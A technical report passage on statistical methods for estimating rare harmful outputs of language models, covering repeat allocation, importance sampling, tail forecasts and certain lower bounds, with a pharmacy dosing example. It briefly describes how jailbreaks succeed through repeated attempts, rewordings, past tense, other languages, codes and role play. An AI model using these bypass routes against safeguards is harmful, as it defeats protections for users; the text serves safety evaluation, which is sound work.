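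Repeats can reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1 + V_w / V_b. Zhou and colleagues found that this limit was 1.34 for the median model, so unlimited repeats would narrow its confidence interval by only 14%. For the model whose results varied most, the interval would narrow by 23%. Repeats had so little effect because about 80% of the problems gave the same result in all five runs.

For this benchmark, the calculated R* rises above one when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, and reaches five when it costs about 88. A tester does not need to know the costs precisely. If a problem really cost ten times as much as 88 runs, using five repeats would make the interval only 1.3% wider than the best choice would. If it cost a tenth as much, the interval would be 9% wider.

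The 14% figure should not be applied to a safety suite. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 for most models, and higher temperatures usually make runs vary more. A given model also either always or never solved most of the problems in their benchmark. In the pharmacy example, where the faulty questions fail half the time, the ceiling is about 2.04, and repeats could narrow the interval by up to 30%.

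### Prompts that share a source

New prompts can also be close to repeats if they come from the same source. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), the main test uses GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants. Qiu took 20 variants from each of 250 templates, collected 64 attempts at each variant from one small mathematics model, and then repeatedly drew suites of 100 problems from these variants. The last column of the table shows how often a 95% confidence interval that ignored the templates contained the true score.

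| Templates | Problems per template | Standard deviation of the score | Intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.65 percentage points | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.88 | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.62 | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.24 | 51% |

The intervals were about equally wide in every row, so a reader could not have told from the reported results that the last suite was so imprecise. The intraclass correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74. With a correlation that high, going from 5 to 10 problems per template doubles the size of the suite but lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

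Other sources matter much less. Qiu also analysed 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software repositories, and found a median correlation within a repository of only 0.034. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of choosing them at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 percentage points, so the 40 tasks were worth about 26 random ones. Because the correlation can vary as widely as from 0.74 to 0.034, testers should measure it for their own suite instead of using a value from another.

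A red-teaming suite that combines ten jailbreak templates with 100 harmful requests has 1,000 different prompts, but results may be correlated among prompts that share a template or a request. For a claim about jailbreaks in general, having only ten templates may limit the evidence more than the number of prompts does.

### Claims about these prompts and claims about all such prompts

Sometimes an owner only wants to know how a system performs on the exact prompts in a suite, for example to compare two versions on a frozen set. Differences between prompts then add no uncertainty, and the variance is V_w / (M × R), which the tester can make as small as needed by adding repeats. For a claim about all prompts of the same kind, the variance also includes V_b / M, which repeats do not reduce.

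Claims about new problems and claims about the tested problems need different confidence intervals. Zhou and colleagues calculated the interval for a model by treating all 495 of its runs as independent. The result was about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about the 99 problems tested. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in their ranking were too close to separate.

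Even for a claim about fixed prompts, the tester needs some repeats to find out how precise the score is. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, and aim to estimate the average over all 4,400 runs. Suppose a tester runs each task once and sees 352 passes, a score of 40%. If 352 tasks always pass and the others never do, that score is exactly right. But if every task passes in two of its five runs, the tester could easily have seen 330 or 370 passes instead, and one run per task isn't enough to tell which case applies.

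With a budget of 1,100 runs, Cheng and colleagues run every task once and then run 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time. If few of the 220 pairs disagree, the score must be fairly precise. They tested this on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, against choosing 1,100 of the 4,400 recorded runs at random. Their method gave narrower intervals on average for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%.

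Testers can also give more repeats to the prompts whose results vary most. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes a method that learns during the evaluation which tasks vary most. With an average of 8 to 64 runs per task, it reduced the variance of the score by 12.8% to 33.6% on average compared with equal repeats. In a fixed suite, testers would have to identify the most variable prompts in a pilot, since they can't adjust the number of repeats as results come in.

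One recent result seems to support covering fewer prompts and repeating each one more. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied language models that judge which of two answers is better. They simulated a benchmark of 128 items, with a budget of 1,536 calls to the judge, to find which of two ways of collecting the judge's votes had the smaller average error across all the items. The last two columns show how often each allocation of calls led to the wrong choice.

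| Items sampled | Repeats | Wrong choice when items were similar | Wrong choice when items differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 26.0% | 19.4% |
| 64 | 2 | 18.6% | 12.3% |
| 32 | 4 | 11.3% | 8.2% |
| 16 | 8 | 6.0% | 9.1% |
| 8 | 16 | 2.1% | 12.7% |

When the items were similar, the best of these allocations ignored 120 of the 128. But Feng and colleagues were not estimating a failure rate. Their calculation multiplies two frequencies that each contain random error, which adds a term to the variance that falls with the square of R. An average failure rate has no such term. If a tester samples M of the N prompts in a fixed benchmark, the variance of the failure rate is approximately

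(1 − M / N) × V_b / M + V_w / (M × R)

For a fixed number of runs, the second term is the same however the tester divides them, and the first falls to zero when M reaches N. If the prompts already exist, the tester should therefore run each one once before repeating any. For a more complicated score, the tester should work out the variance before adopting this rule.

### Failures that only repeats can reveal

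An average can hide large differences between prompts. Among the 384 attacks that Freenor and colleagues repeated, many almost never succeeded, while others succeeded much more often. Running each attack only once would not distinguish a reliable attack from a weak one that happened to succeed. Developers need to know the difference because a failure that occurs in half of all runs is much easier to reproduce and study than one that occurs in 2%.

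Repeats are essential when a particular prompt matters and its failures are rare. Suppose a common question about a child's dose gets a dangerous answer once in 2,000 runs. A suite that includes the question five times has a 0.25% chance of revealing the failure, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 6,000 runs of that question. Running thousands of other questions would provide no direct evidence about this failure.

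Attackers can also resend a prompt until it works. A jailbreak that succeeds in 0.1% of runs has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. For a claim about an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts, the relevant trial is the whole series, and a single refusal is weak evidence of how the series would end.

These reasons apply to prompts that the owner has reason to worry about, such as those from past incidents. If the aim is to see any failure among prompts drawn at random, new prompts are at least as good as repeats, because using runs for repeats never lowers the chance of seeing no failures when the system can fail.

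Methods that save runs by stopping early can stop too soon on a prompt that has always passed, because it appears to have no variation left to measure. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a method from the UK AI Security Institute that stops repeating an item once its estimate is precise or stable enough. In a test with 200 items and ten repeats, the method removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs without changing the overall conclusions. It samples more cautiously when the measured success rate is close to zero, since a rare success may then be the most important result. An owner looking for rare failures needs the same caution when the pass rate is close to 100%. Even then, plain repetition requires a very large number of runs to find harmful outputs that appear only once in 10,000 samples of a prompt.

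### A procedure for dividing the runs

The tester should start with a *pilot*, a small trial evaluation that measures the two variances. Suppose the pharmacy asks 200 dosing questions twice each. Two questions fail both times and four fail once, so there are eight failures in 400 runs, or 2%.

Two runs of the same prompt disagree with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i), so V_w is half the share of pairs that disagree. Four of the 200 pairs disagree, or 2%, so V_w is about 0.01. For pass/fail results, V_b and V_w add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall failure rate. That sum is 0.0196 here, so V_b is about 0.0096. At $5 per prompt and $0.05 per run, the formula gives ten repeats.

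These estimates are rough, because four disagreements in 200 pairs are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. At the low end, the best number of repeats would be four, but using ten instead would widen the interval by less than 2%. When failures are much rarer, the pilot may contain none, and the tester can then cautiously assume that ρ is 1, which means counting only the prompts.

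For prompts that come from templates, Qiu recommends running a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources and keeping those sources out of the main evaluation. For GSM-Symbolic, the pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 needed for a 100-problem evaluation, so it was worth running only if the tester could reuse its estimates. Results from earlier systems can serve as a pilot that needs no new model calls. On SWE-bench Verified, results from ten earlier submissions predicted the effect of concentrating tasks in two or more repositories to within 3% for a typical new submission, and results from three were nearly as accurate.

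Next, the tester sets the number of prompts and repeats, reserves extra runs for the prompts whose failures could be most severe, and freezes the suite. The tester should either leave the extra runs out of the average or reweight them, because otherwise those prompts would influence it too much.

After running the suite, the tester should recalculate the variances and compare them with the pilot's. To get a confidence interval for new prompts, they can repeatedly resample whole prompts, or whole templates if prompts share them, and measure how much the score changes. This works poorly with few templates. When Qiu resampled ten templates, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. Multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the pilot's design effect raised that to 93%.

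Resampling fails if every run passes, because every resampled suite also passes. The tester can instead count each prompt as one trial. If all 181 questions pass all ten of their runs, the 95% upper bound on the share of questions that would fail at least once in ten runs is about 1.6%. The failure rate per run cannot exceed that share, so the same bound applies to it, however strongly the repeats are correlated. Treating the 1,810 runs as independent would give a bound of 0.17%, about ten times lower than the evidence supports.

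## Estimating failures too rare for plain sampling

In plain sampling, a tester runs the system as users would and counts the failures. This takes many runs when failures are rare. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.01%, for example, takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single run can miss. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests from the public benchmark StrongREJECT, with no jailbreaks attached. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

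| Model | Harmful with one greedy output | Harmful at least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples. A request counts the same whether one or 5,000 of its 10,000 answers are harmful, so the results show what a persistent attacker could obtain, not how often an ordinary user would see harm.

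Errors by the judge, a small fine-tuned language model, could inflate the last column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never failed would appear to answer 63% of the requests harmfully. The much lower figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, although the rate may have differed for other models' answers.

The experiment used more than three million answers per model, and few owners could collect that many after every update. Testers can manage with fewer answers if they use more information about each run than whether it passed or failed.

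### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* is a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of rare events. The tester draws from a distribution in which failures are common, then corrects for having done so. For a language model, the tester first needs a *proposal model*, which fails more often than the original. They sample answers from the proposal and judge each one. For every failure, they calculate the probability of that exact answer under the original model and divide it by its probability under the proposal. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these ratios divided by the number of answers sampled, including the acceptable ones:

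estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P_original(x) / P_proposal(x)

Here k is the number of answers sampled, and h(x) is 1 if answer x is a failure and 0 if it is not.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives a dangerous answer to one question in 0.01% of runs. The dangerous answer usually gives the adult dose, but sometimes it tells the parent to double the next dose after missing one. The pharmacy samples 500 answers from a proposal distribution that makes both mistakes far more often.

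| Answer | Original model | Proposal | Ratio | Times seen | Sum of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult dose | 0.008% | 16% | 0.0005 | 75 | 0.0375 |
| Doubled dose | 0.002% | 2% | 0.001 | 12 | 0.0120 |
| Acceptable | 99.99% | 82% | not needed | 413 | 0 |

The ratios add up to 0.0495, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 0.0099%. The standard error of such an estimate is about 10% of the true rate. Plain sampling would need a million runs to be that precise, and 500 plain runs would show no failures 95% of the time.

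Savings in practice are much smaller, partly because real answers do not fall into two groups with known ratios. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the original model gives every token a 5% higher probability than the proposal does, the ratio is about 130 after 100 tokens and more than 10²¹ after 1,000. A few answers with very large ratios can then dominate the estimate. A good proposal therefore has to fail often while otherwise staying close to the original model.

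Angell and colleagues used less safe versions of each model as candidate proposals. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the version that should give the least variable estimates, then applied it to all the requests. They report that the method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate failure rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

### How well the estimates hold up

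Angell and colleagues checked the method by comparing estimates from 1,000 proposal samples per request with the failure rates in 10,000 plain samples. The two agreed closely for most requests. They also tested two models on 20 leading questions designed to bring out sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 designed to bring out invented facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

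The brute-force check is weakest for the rarest failures, where the method would be most useful. A request with a failure rate of 0.01% has a 37% chance of showing no failures in 10,000 plain samples, and the comparison left out requests for which plain sampling found no failures. Even ten failures in 10,000 samples are compatible with any rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Some published estimates are far too low for plain sampling to check, such as one in 200 billion for one request to Phi-4.

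*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate. The table shows the averages over five repetitions.

| Kind of request | Rate in 10,000 plain samples | Importance-sampling estimate | Error | Proposal's failure rate | Effective number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
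| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 31% | 2.3% | 5.9 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 44% | 1.9% | 4.7 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 129% | 0.4% | 1.0 |

The last column gives the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the ratios, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of failures when all their ratios are equal, and falls towards one when a single ratio dominates. In the pharmacy example, the 87 failures have an effective sample size of about 80. The estimate for illegal goods depended almost entirely on one answer at a time.

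A proposal is supposed to fail much more often than the original model, but for the first two kinds of request it failed less often. The errors therefore probably reflect the proposal used in this test more than importance sampling in general. Liu and colleagues were also comparing importance sampling with their own method. With 1,024 plain samples, the standard errors for those two rates would have been only about 19% and 16% of the rates themselves, so a tester would not have needed a proposal.

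### Failures that the proposal misses

The formula is correct only if the proposal can produce every failure that the original can. Suppose the pharmacy's proposal never produces advice to double a dose. The estimate will then settle at 0.008% instead of 0.01%, however many answers the tester samples, and the results won't show that a fifth of the failure rate is missing.

A proposal that produces the failure very rarely causes almost as much trouble. If it recommends doubling the dose once in 100,000 answers, that answer has a ratio of 2. A tester who samples 500 answers will miss it 99.5% of the time and get an estimate about 20% too low. In the other 0.5% of cases, the estimate jumps to about 0.4%, 40 times the true rate. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true rate, even though almost every individual estimate is wrong.

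Importance sampling can underestimate the failure rate if the definition of failure changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues used a very small story-writing model and counted a story as a failure if a classifier scored its toxicity above a threshold. They then lowered the threshold, so that more stories counted as failures, and reused the old samples. Importance sampling estimated the new failure rate at 0.012%, while plain sampling estimated it at 0.029%. An owner who adds a new kind of harm to the definition should therefore choose a new proposal and sample again.

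A proposal that seldom fails and a low effective number of failures are both warning signs, but an estimate can be unreliable without either. In another test on the story-writing model, the true failure rate was about one in 80,000, the proposal failed in 45% of samples, and the effective number of failures was 747. Yet the estimates had a standard deviation more than twice their average, and about 11% of them were zero. Repeating the whole procedure with new random seeds reveals this instability. To find failures that every repetition misses, the tester needs a different proposal or a collection of bad answers from past incidents. If one of those answers has a very large ratio, the proposal produces that kind of failure too rarely.

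Liu and colleagues' own method, the *weighted ensemble*, avoids the problem of missing failure types by sampling only from the original model. It starts many answers and gives each an equal share of the probability. At intervals, it groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies answers in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, keeping each group's total share the same. For example, if a group likely to fail contains two answers with a 1% share each, and the method copies them to make ten, each of the ten gets 0.2%. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failed answers' shares at the end.

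The estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, but poor grouping makes it useless. When Liu and colleagues grouped answers at random, 91% of the estimates were zero. On the story task, the method was up to about twice as efficient as plain sampling when they grouped answers by the model's internal activations at first and by the classifier's score later. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method's errors for the three kinds of request in the table were 14%, 16% and 26%.

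Estimation methods can also be consistently too high or too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied the probability that a random input makes a model choose a particular next token, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. It used models with only one to four layers, for which earlier researchers had run more than four billion inputs to establish the true values. Methods that searched for inputs that produced the token often found none and returned zero. A method that recombined parts of the model's activations never returned zero, but it overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens. The paper's own method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

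The new method performed best or roughly tied when underestimates and overestimates were about equally harmful, but the method that overestimated performed best when underestimates were much more harmful. An owner deciding whether to release a system may prefer that method, because an underestimate could lead them to release a dangerous one.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

Estimating the failure rate of each prompt in a suite does not show how high the worst failure rate in deployment will be, because deployment involves more prompts and will usually include some that fail more often. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how the highest failure rate rises with the number of prompts, using *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

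One method converts each prompt's failure rate p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores in the evaluation. It assumes that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, fits a line to the ten scores, and extends it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a failure rate of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least 10⁻⁴. Going from 100 to 1,000 prompts then reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase reduces it by a third again, to 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%. If the highest rate in the evaluation had been 10⁻⁵, the forecast would have been about 50 times lower. Fitting ten points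 makes the line less sensitive to any one prompt, but the forecast still depends on a small part of the evaluation.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the forecasts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each prompt, they calculated the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which didn't require sampling any answers. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

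The extreme-value forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of 250) for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the prompts. 72% of the extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Given the average error, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of about 3,000 or more. When the method used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten. The extreme-value method underestimated, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

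When the target was 10,000 prompts, increasing the number of evaluation prompts from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error from 2.15 to 1.29 orders of magnitude.

Checking for a fixed sentence only approximates harm, since a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and checked them for a keyword. The average error was a factor of about 1.5, and 17 percentage points in absolute terms. The highest failure rates must therefore have been large, so the result is little evidence about rare failures.

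The tail may not follow a straight line, or the evaluation may be too small to reach the part that does. A tester can check by fitting the line to 100 of 1,000 evaluation prompts and comparing the forecast with the other 900, or by refitting with five or twenty scores instead of ten to see whether the forecast changes. These checks cannot confirm that the line continues to a billion prompts. Jones and colleagues made forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the evaluation.

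They also drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source, so they did not test what happens when use changes. Attackers can adapt, and users may find new purposes for the system. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest failure rate among real prompts after release, so the owner could see whether it was rising faster than forecast.

### Forecasts based on estimated harm

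Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with an importance-sampling estimate of how often each prompt draws any harmful answer. If F(t) is the share of evaluation prompts with a failure rate of at most t, their forecast of the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is

1 − F(t)^n

They used the observed shares rather than fitting a line to the tail, so their forecast cannot go beyond the highest failure rate in the evaluation. If none of the roughly 2,300 prompts in their evaluation set had a failure rate above 10%, the formula would give zero chance of finding a prompt with a rate above 10% among 1,000 new ones. But by the rule of three, up to 0.13% of prompts could still have rates that high, and at that upper limit the chance would be about 73%.

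The forecasts matched the results well, but the test was easy. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, then randomly assigned 30% of the rewordings to the evaluation set and 70% to a simulated deployment set. Rewording often changed the failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so the new prompts were not just repeats, but nearly every request in the deployment set also had rewordings in the evaluation set. A better test would put all the rewordings of a request in the same set. The deployment set was also little more than twice as large as the evaluation set.

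### Lower bounds that are certain

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* describes a way to calculate a lower bound on the failure rate for one prompt. Estimates and forecasts can be too high or too low, but the true rate cannot be below this bound. The bound can be above zero before any sampled run fails, unlike the 95% lower confidence bound from plain sampling, which also has a 5% chance of being wrong.

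A model's possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds a token. Multiplying the token probabilities along a path gives the probability that an answer begins that way. A program searches a small part of the tree, starting with the branches that look most likely to become harmful. When a checker flags a partial answer, the program adds its probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch. If it finds two separate harmful beginnings with probabilities of 3 in a million and 1 in a million, the failure rate is at least 4 in a million.

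The counted branches do not overlap, so their total probability can never exceed the true rate. A poor search may miss most of the harmful answers, but this only makes the bound lower. Searching longer can raise the bound but never reduce it.

The certainty depends on the checker being right and on a harmful partial answer staying harmful whatever follows. The pharmacy could not always rely on the second assumption, because an answer that begins with the adult dose might go on to warn that it is too much for a child. The program would then have to judge only complete answers.

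In the paper's experiments, each calculation was limited to 1,000 generated tokens. Plain sampling with the same limit found no failures, so its lower bounds were all zero. The search usually gave a bound above zero, but most were tiny. The highest was about one in 750,000 for Llama-3.2-3B and about one in 33 trillion for Phi-4. The comparison also put plain sampling at a disadvantage. Judging by the reported confidence intervals, 1,000 tokens allowed only about a dozen answers from Phi-4 and between 30 and 95 from Llama-3.2-3B. In most of the experiments, the checker flagged any answer that contained one of three listed terms, which is a crude test for harm.

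The harmful answers may be more useful than the bound, because developers can use them in further training. In one experiment, the search found an unlikely token after which the model answered harmfully. Plain sampling would almost never have revealed this failure.

A lower bound on the failure rate can show that a system is too dangerous, but never that it is safe. If the owner requires a failure rate below one in a million, a lower bound of 4 in a million shows that the system doesn't meet the requirement. A lower bound of zero is compatible with any failure rate, because the search may have missed the failures. A tester could in principle get an upper bound from the same tree by adding up the probabilities of acceptable answers and subtracting the total from 1. But to show a failure rate below 0.01%, they would have to find complete, acceptable answers with a total probability above 99.99%,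 and all but the shortest answers have far too many possible wordings for that.

### Who can use these methods

Most of these methods need more access than an outside tester of a commercial model has.

| Method | Access needed | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Probabilities of whole answers, and the weights to make the proposal | Open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters |
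| Weighted ensemble | The ability to resume partial answers, and activations for the better version | Open models with up to 8 billion parameters |
| Extreme-value forecast with a fixed sentence | Probability of that sentence after each prompt | Claude 3 and 3.5 models |
| Extreme-value forecast from repeated sampling | Outputs only | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Certain lower bound | Token probabilities and activations | Small open models, including Phi-4 |

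Only one method in the table, the forecast from repeated sampling, is fully black-box, and it needs many runs. Sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts takes 100,000 runs, and 100 answers are still too few to measure a failure rate of one in 10,000 on a single prompt. The pharmacy could instead ask the model's developer to run the other methods and report the settings, the warning signs and the results of repeated estimates.

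The evidence for importance sampling, the weighted ensemble and the lower bounds comes only from small open models, so it does not show how well they would work on current commercial models. Angell and colleagues also tested only single questions, on models that do not reason before answering. For longer conversations, they give a formula that multiplies the ratios from every turn, with the tester simulating the user. In a long agent task, that product could cover many thousands of tokens, which would make it even harder to keep a few extreme ratios from dominating the estimate.

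## Whether the risk model holds for language models and agents

Most methods for estimating rare failures need access to a model's internals, so an outside tester will often have to rely on a score such as remaining risk. Stoelinga and Timmer designed that score for conventional software. It depends on seven assumptions, some of them unstated, and language models and agents violate all seven to some degree. Some of the resulting errors make the score too low and others make it too high. Most of these errors can be corrected by changing the inputs to the updating formula while keeping the formula itself.

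### Inputs in the same class behave alike

In the 2009 model, one input can represent its whole class because a system that handles it correctly should handle the rest correctly too. With a language model, a harmless rewording can break this assumption. Angell and colleagues give these estimates for two requests picked at random from those they reworded.

| Request | Model | Harmful answers, original wording | Harmful answers, worst of 25 rewordings |
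|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 1 in 200 billion | 0.15% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7.1 million | 0.14% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | none found | 14% |

A typical rewording would have a smaller effect than the worst of 25, and the lowest rates are too low for plain sampling to confirm. Even so, a tester who ran the original question about xenophobia 500 times on Phi-4 would almost certainly see 500 passes. With an assumed failure probability of 1%, those passes would cut the odds of a fault by a factor of about 150, even though another wording of the same question produces a harmful answer about one time in five.

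The form of a prompt can also affect scores. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which sycophancy scores differed by 24 percentage points between prompts phrased as questions and other prompts.

The tester can correct the score by drawing a new wording at random for every run. Each run then reveals the fault with the average failure probability of the class, and the formula is correct if p_f equals that average, however much the failure probability varies between wordings. If the tester of Phi-4 had drawn from the original and its 25 rewordings this way, the chance of 500 passes would have been at most 2.6%.

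Tests of agents also need to vary the environment. Huo and colleagues point out that an agent resolving a software issue often takes more than 40 steps, so a tester who varies only the opening request will miss much of the variation within the class.

### Faults are independent

Whether faults are related affects how much a pass changes the risk estimate, but not the risk before testing, because expected values add even when faults are related. Suppose a suite covers ten categories of harmful request, each with a weight of 1 and a 10% chance of a fault that would show in 2% of runs. The table shows the total risk under three possible relationships between the faults.

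| Relationship between the faults | Before testing | After 100 passes in one category | After a failure in one category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 0.91 | 1.9 |
| One shared weakness affects all ten categories | 1 | 0.15 | 10 |
| Exactly one category is faulty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the categories share a weakness, a pass in one is also evidence about the other nine, so assuming independence makes the score too high after a clean result and far too low after a failure. The last row might apply if users' complaints had shown that exactly one category was faulty, but not which one. If every category then passed 100 runs, the independent model would give a risk of 0.15, but the actual risk would still be 1.

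Shared weaknesses are likely in language models. Angell and colleagues made a less safe version of each model by adding a single vector to its activations, using the same setting for all requests. This suggests that refusals of quite different requests depend partly on the same mechanism. Outside attackers, who cannot change activations, can still change the wording of a request. Kaur notes that a model may have learned to refuse certain sentence patterns instead of the harm itself, and that published attacks exploit this with the past tense, other languages, codes and role play. None of these tricks is specific to one category of harm. Huo and colleagues explain that an agent's mistake early in a task can cause errors in many later steps.

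A shared weakness also changes what the average means. If faults are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten categories is faulty is 65%. If they all come from a single shared weakness, the chance is 10%, but all ten categories are then faulty at once.

The tester can give each shared cause its own probability, as Wooff and colleagues do in their networks of related faults, or calculate the score under both extremes and report the range. A pass counts as evidence about a shared weakness only if the run could have exposed it. For example, if a role-play attack would break all ten categories, passes on plain requests give almost no evidence about that weakness.

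### The failure probability is known and constant

Suppose p_e is 0.05 and a fault, if it exists, would show in exactly 1% of runs. After 500 passes, the probability that the fault exists is 0.00035. In practice, a tester might know only that such faults show in 1% of runs on average and some show much less often.

A *beta distribution* is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. The distribution Beta(0.5, 49.5) has a mean of 0.5 / 50 = 1%, but half of its values are below about 0.46% and a quarter are below 0.1%. With this spread, the chance that a fault stays hidden through n runs is the product

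(49.5 / 50) × (50.5 / 51) × … × ((48.5 + n) / (49 + n))

Each factor is the chance that a faulty class passes the next run after passing all the earlier ones. The factors rise from 99% for the first run to 99.91% for the 500th, because a fault that has stayed hidden through many runs probably shows rarely. Later passes are therefore weaker evidence than earlier ones.

| After 500 passes | p_f exactly 1% | p_f spread around 1% |
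|---|---|---|
| Chance that a fault stays hidden | 0.0066 | 0.30 |
| Probability of a fault | 0.00035 | 0.0155 |
| Actual coverage of the class | 99.3% | 69% |

The spread makes a fault about 45 times more likely after the same 500 passes. It would take about 1.1 million passes to bring the probability down to 0.00035. Ignoring the spread always understates the probability of a fault, because for a given average p_f, any spread raises the chance that a fault stays hidden.

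The effect on users is smaller than a factor of 45. With the spread in p_f, a fault still undetected after 500 passing runs would appear in only about 0.09% of runs on average, so the expected failure rate is about four times as high as with a fixed p_f. Remaining risk counts every fault at full weight, however rarely it appears, so the score is very sensitive to the rarest faults.

To correct the formula, the tester can replace (1 − p_f)^n with its average over the spread of p_f values. Splitting the prior between two values of p_f, as described earlier, roughly approximates this. The tester could fit the spread to how often past faults showed, but the spread should extend to lower values than the record suggests because people tend to find the most visible faults. Failure probabilities can also change when a provider updates the model, so passes from before an update are weaker evidence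 about the current system.

### The judge is right

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, relate the failure rate that a judge reports to the true failure rate p:

reported rate = f + (s − f) × p

Here s is the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of real failures that it flags, and f is its *false-alarm rate*, the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. If the judge flags nothing in n independent runs, the 95% upper bound on the reported rate is about 3/n. The reported rate is at least s × p, since false alarms can only add to it. Therefore s × p is at most 3/n, and

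p ≤ 3 / (n × s)

A judge that misses half of all failures doubles the number of runs needed to support a claim. The equivalent change in the risk formula replaces p_f with s × p_f, where s is the judge's sensitivity. Both corrections assume that the judge has some chance of catching every kind of failure. Huo and colleagues say that many agent failures are visible only in the record of the agent's steps. A judge that reads only the final answer has zero sensitivity to those failures, so no number of clean runs can show that they are rare.

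Judges differ in which kind of error they make more often. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests how language models handle human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, whatever instructions they received. Fanar missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm when its instructions included no examples, and about five when they did. Another judge raised false alarms more often than it missed violations.

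In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, the judge's errors were mostly false alarms. People labelled 500 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had flagged 183 of the 186 unsafe answers (a sensitivity of 98.4%) and 43 of the 314 safe ones (a false-alarm rate of 13.7%).

A judge's accuracy also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at recognising unsafe financial advice and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. Its tests gave the judges no reference answers. A wrong dose is probably closer to bad financial advice, because the text looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know the right figure.

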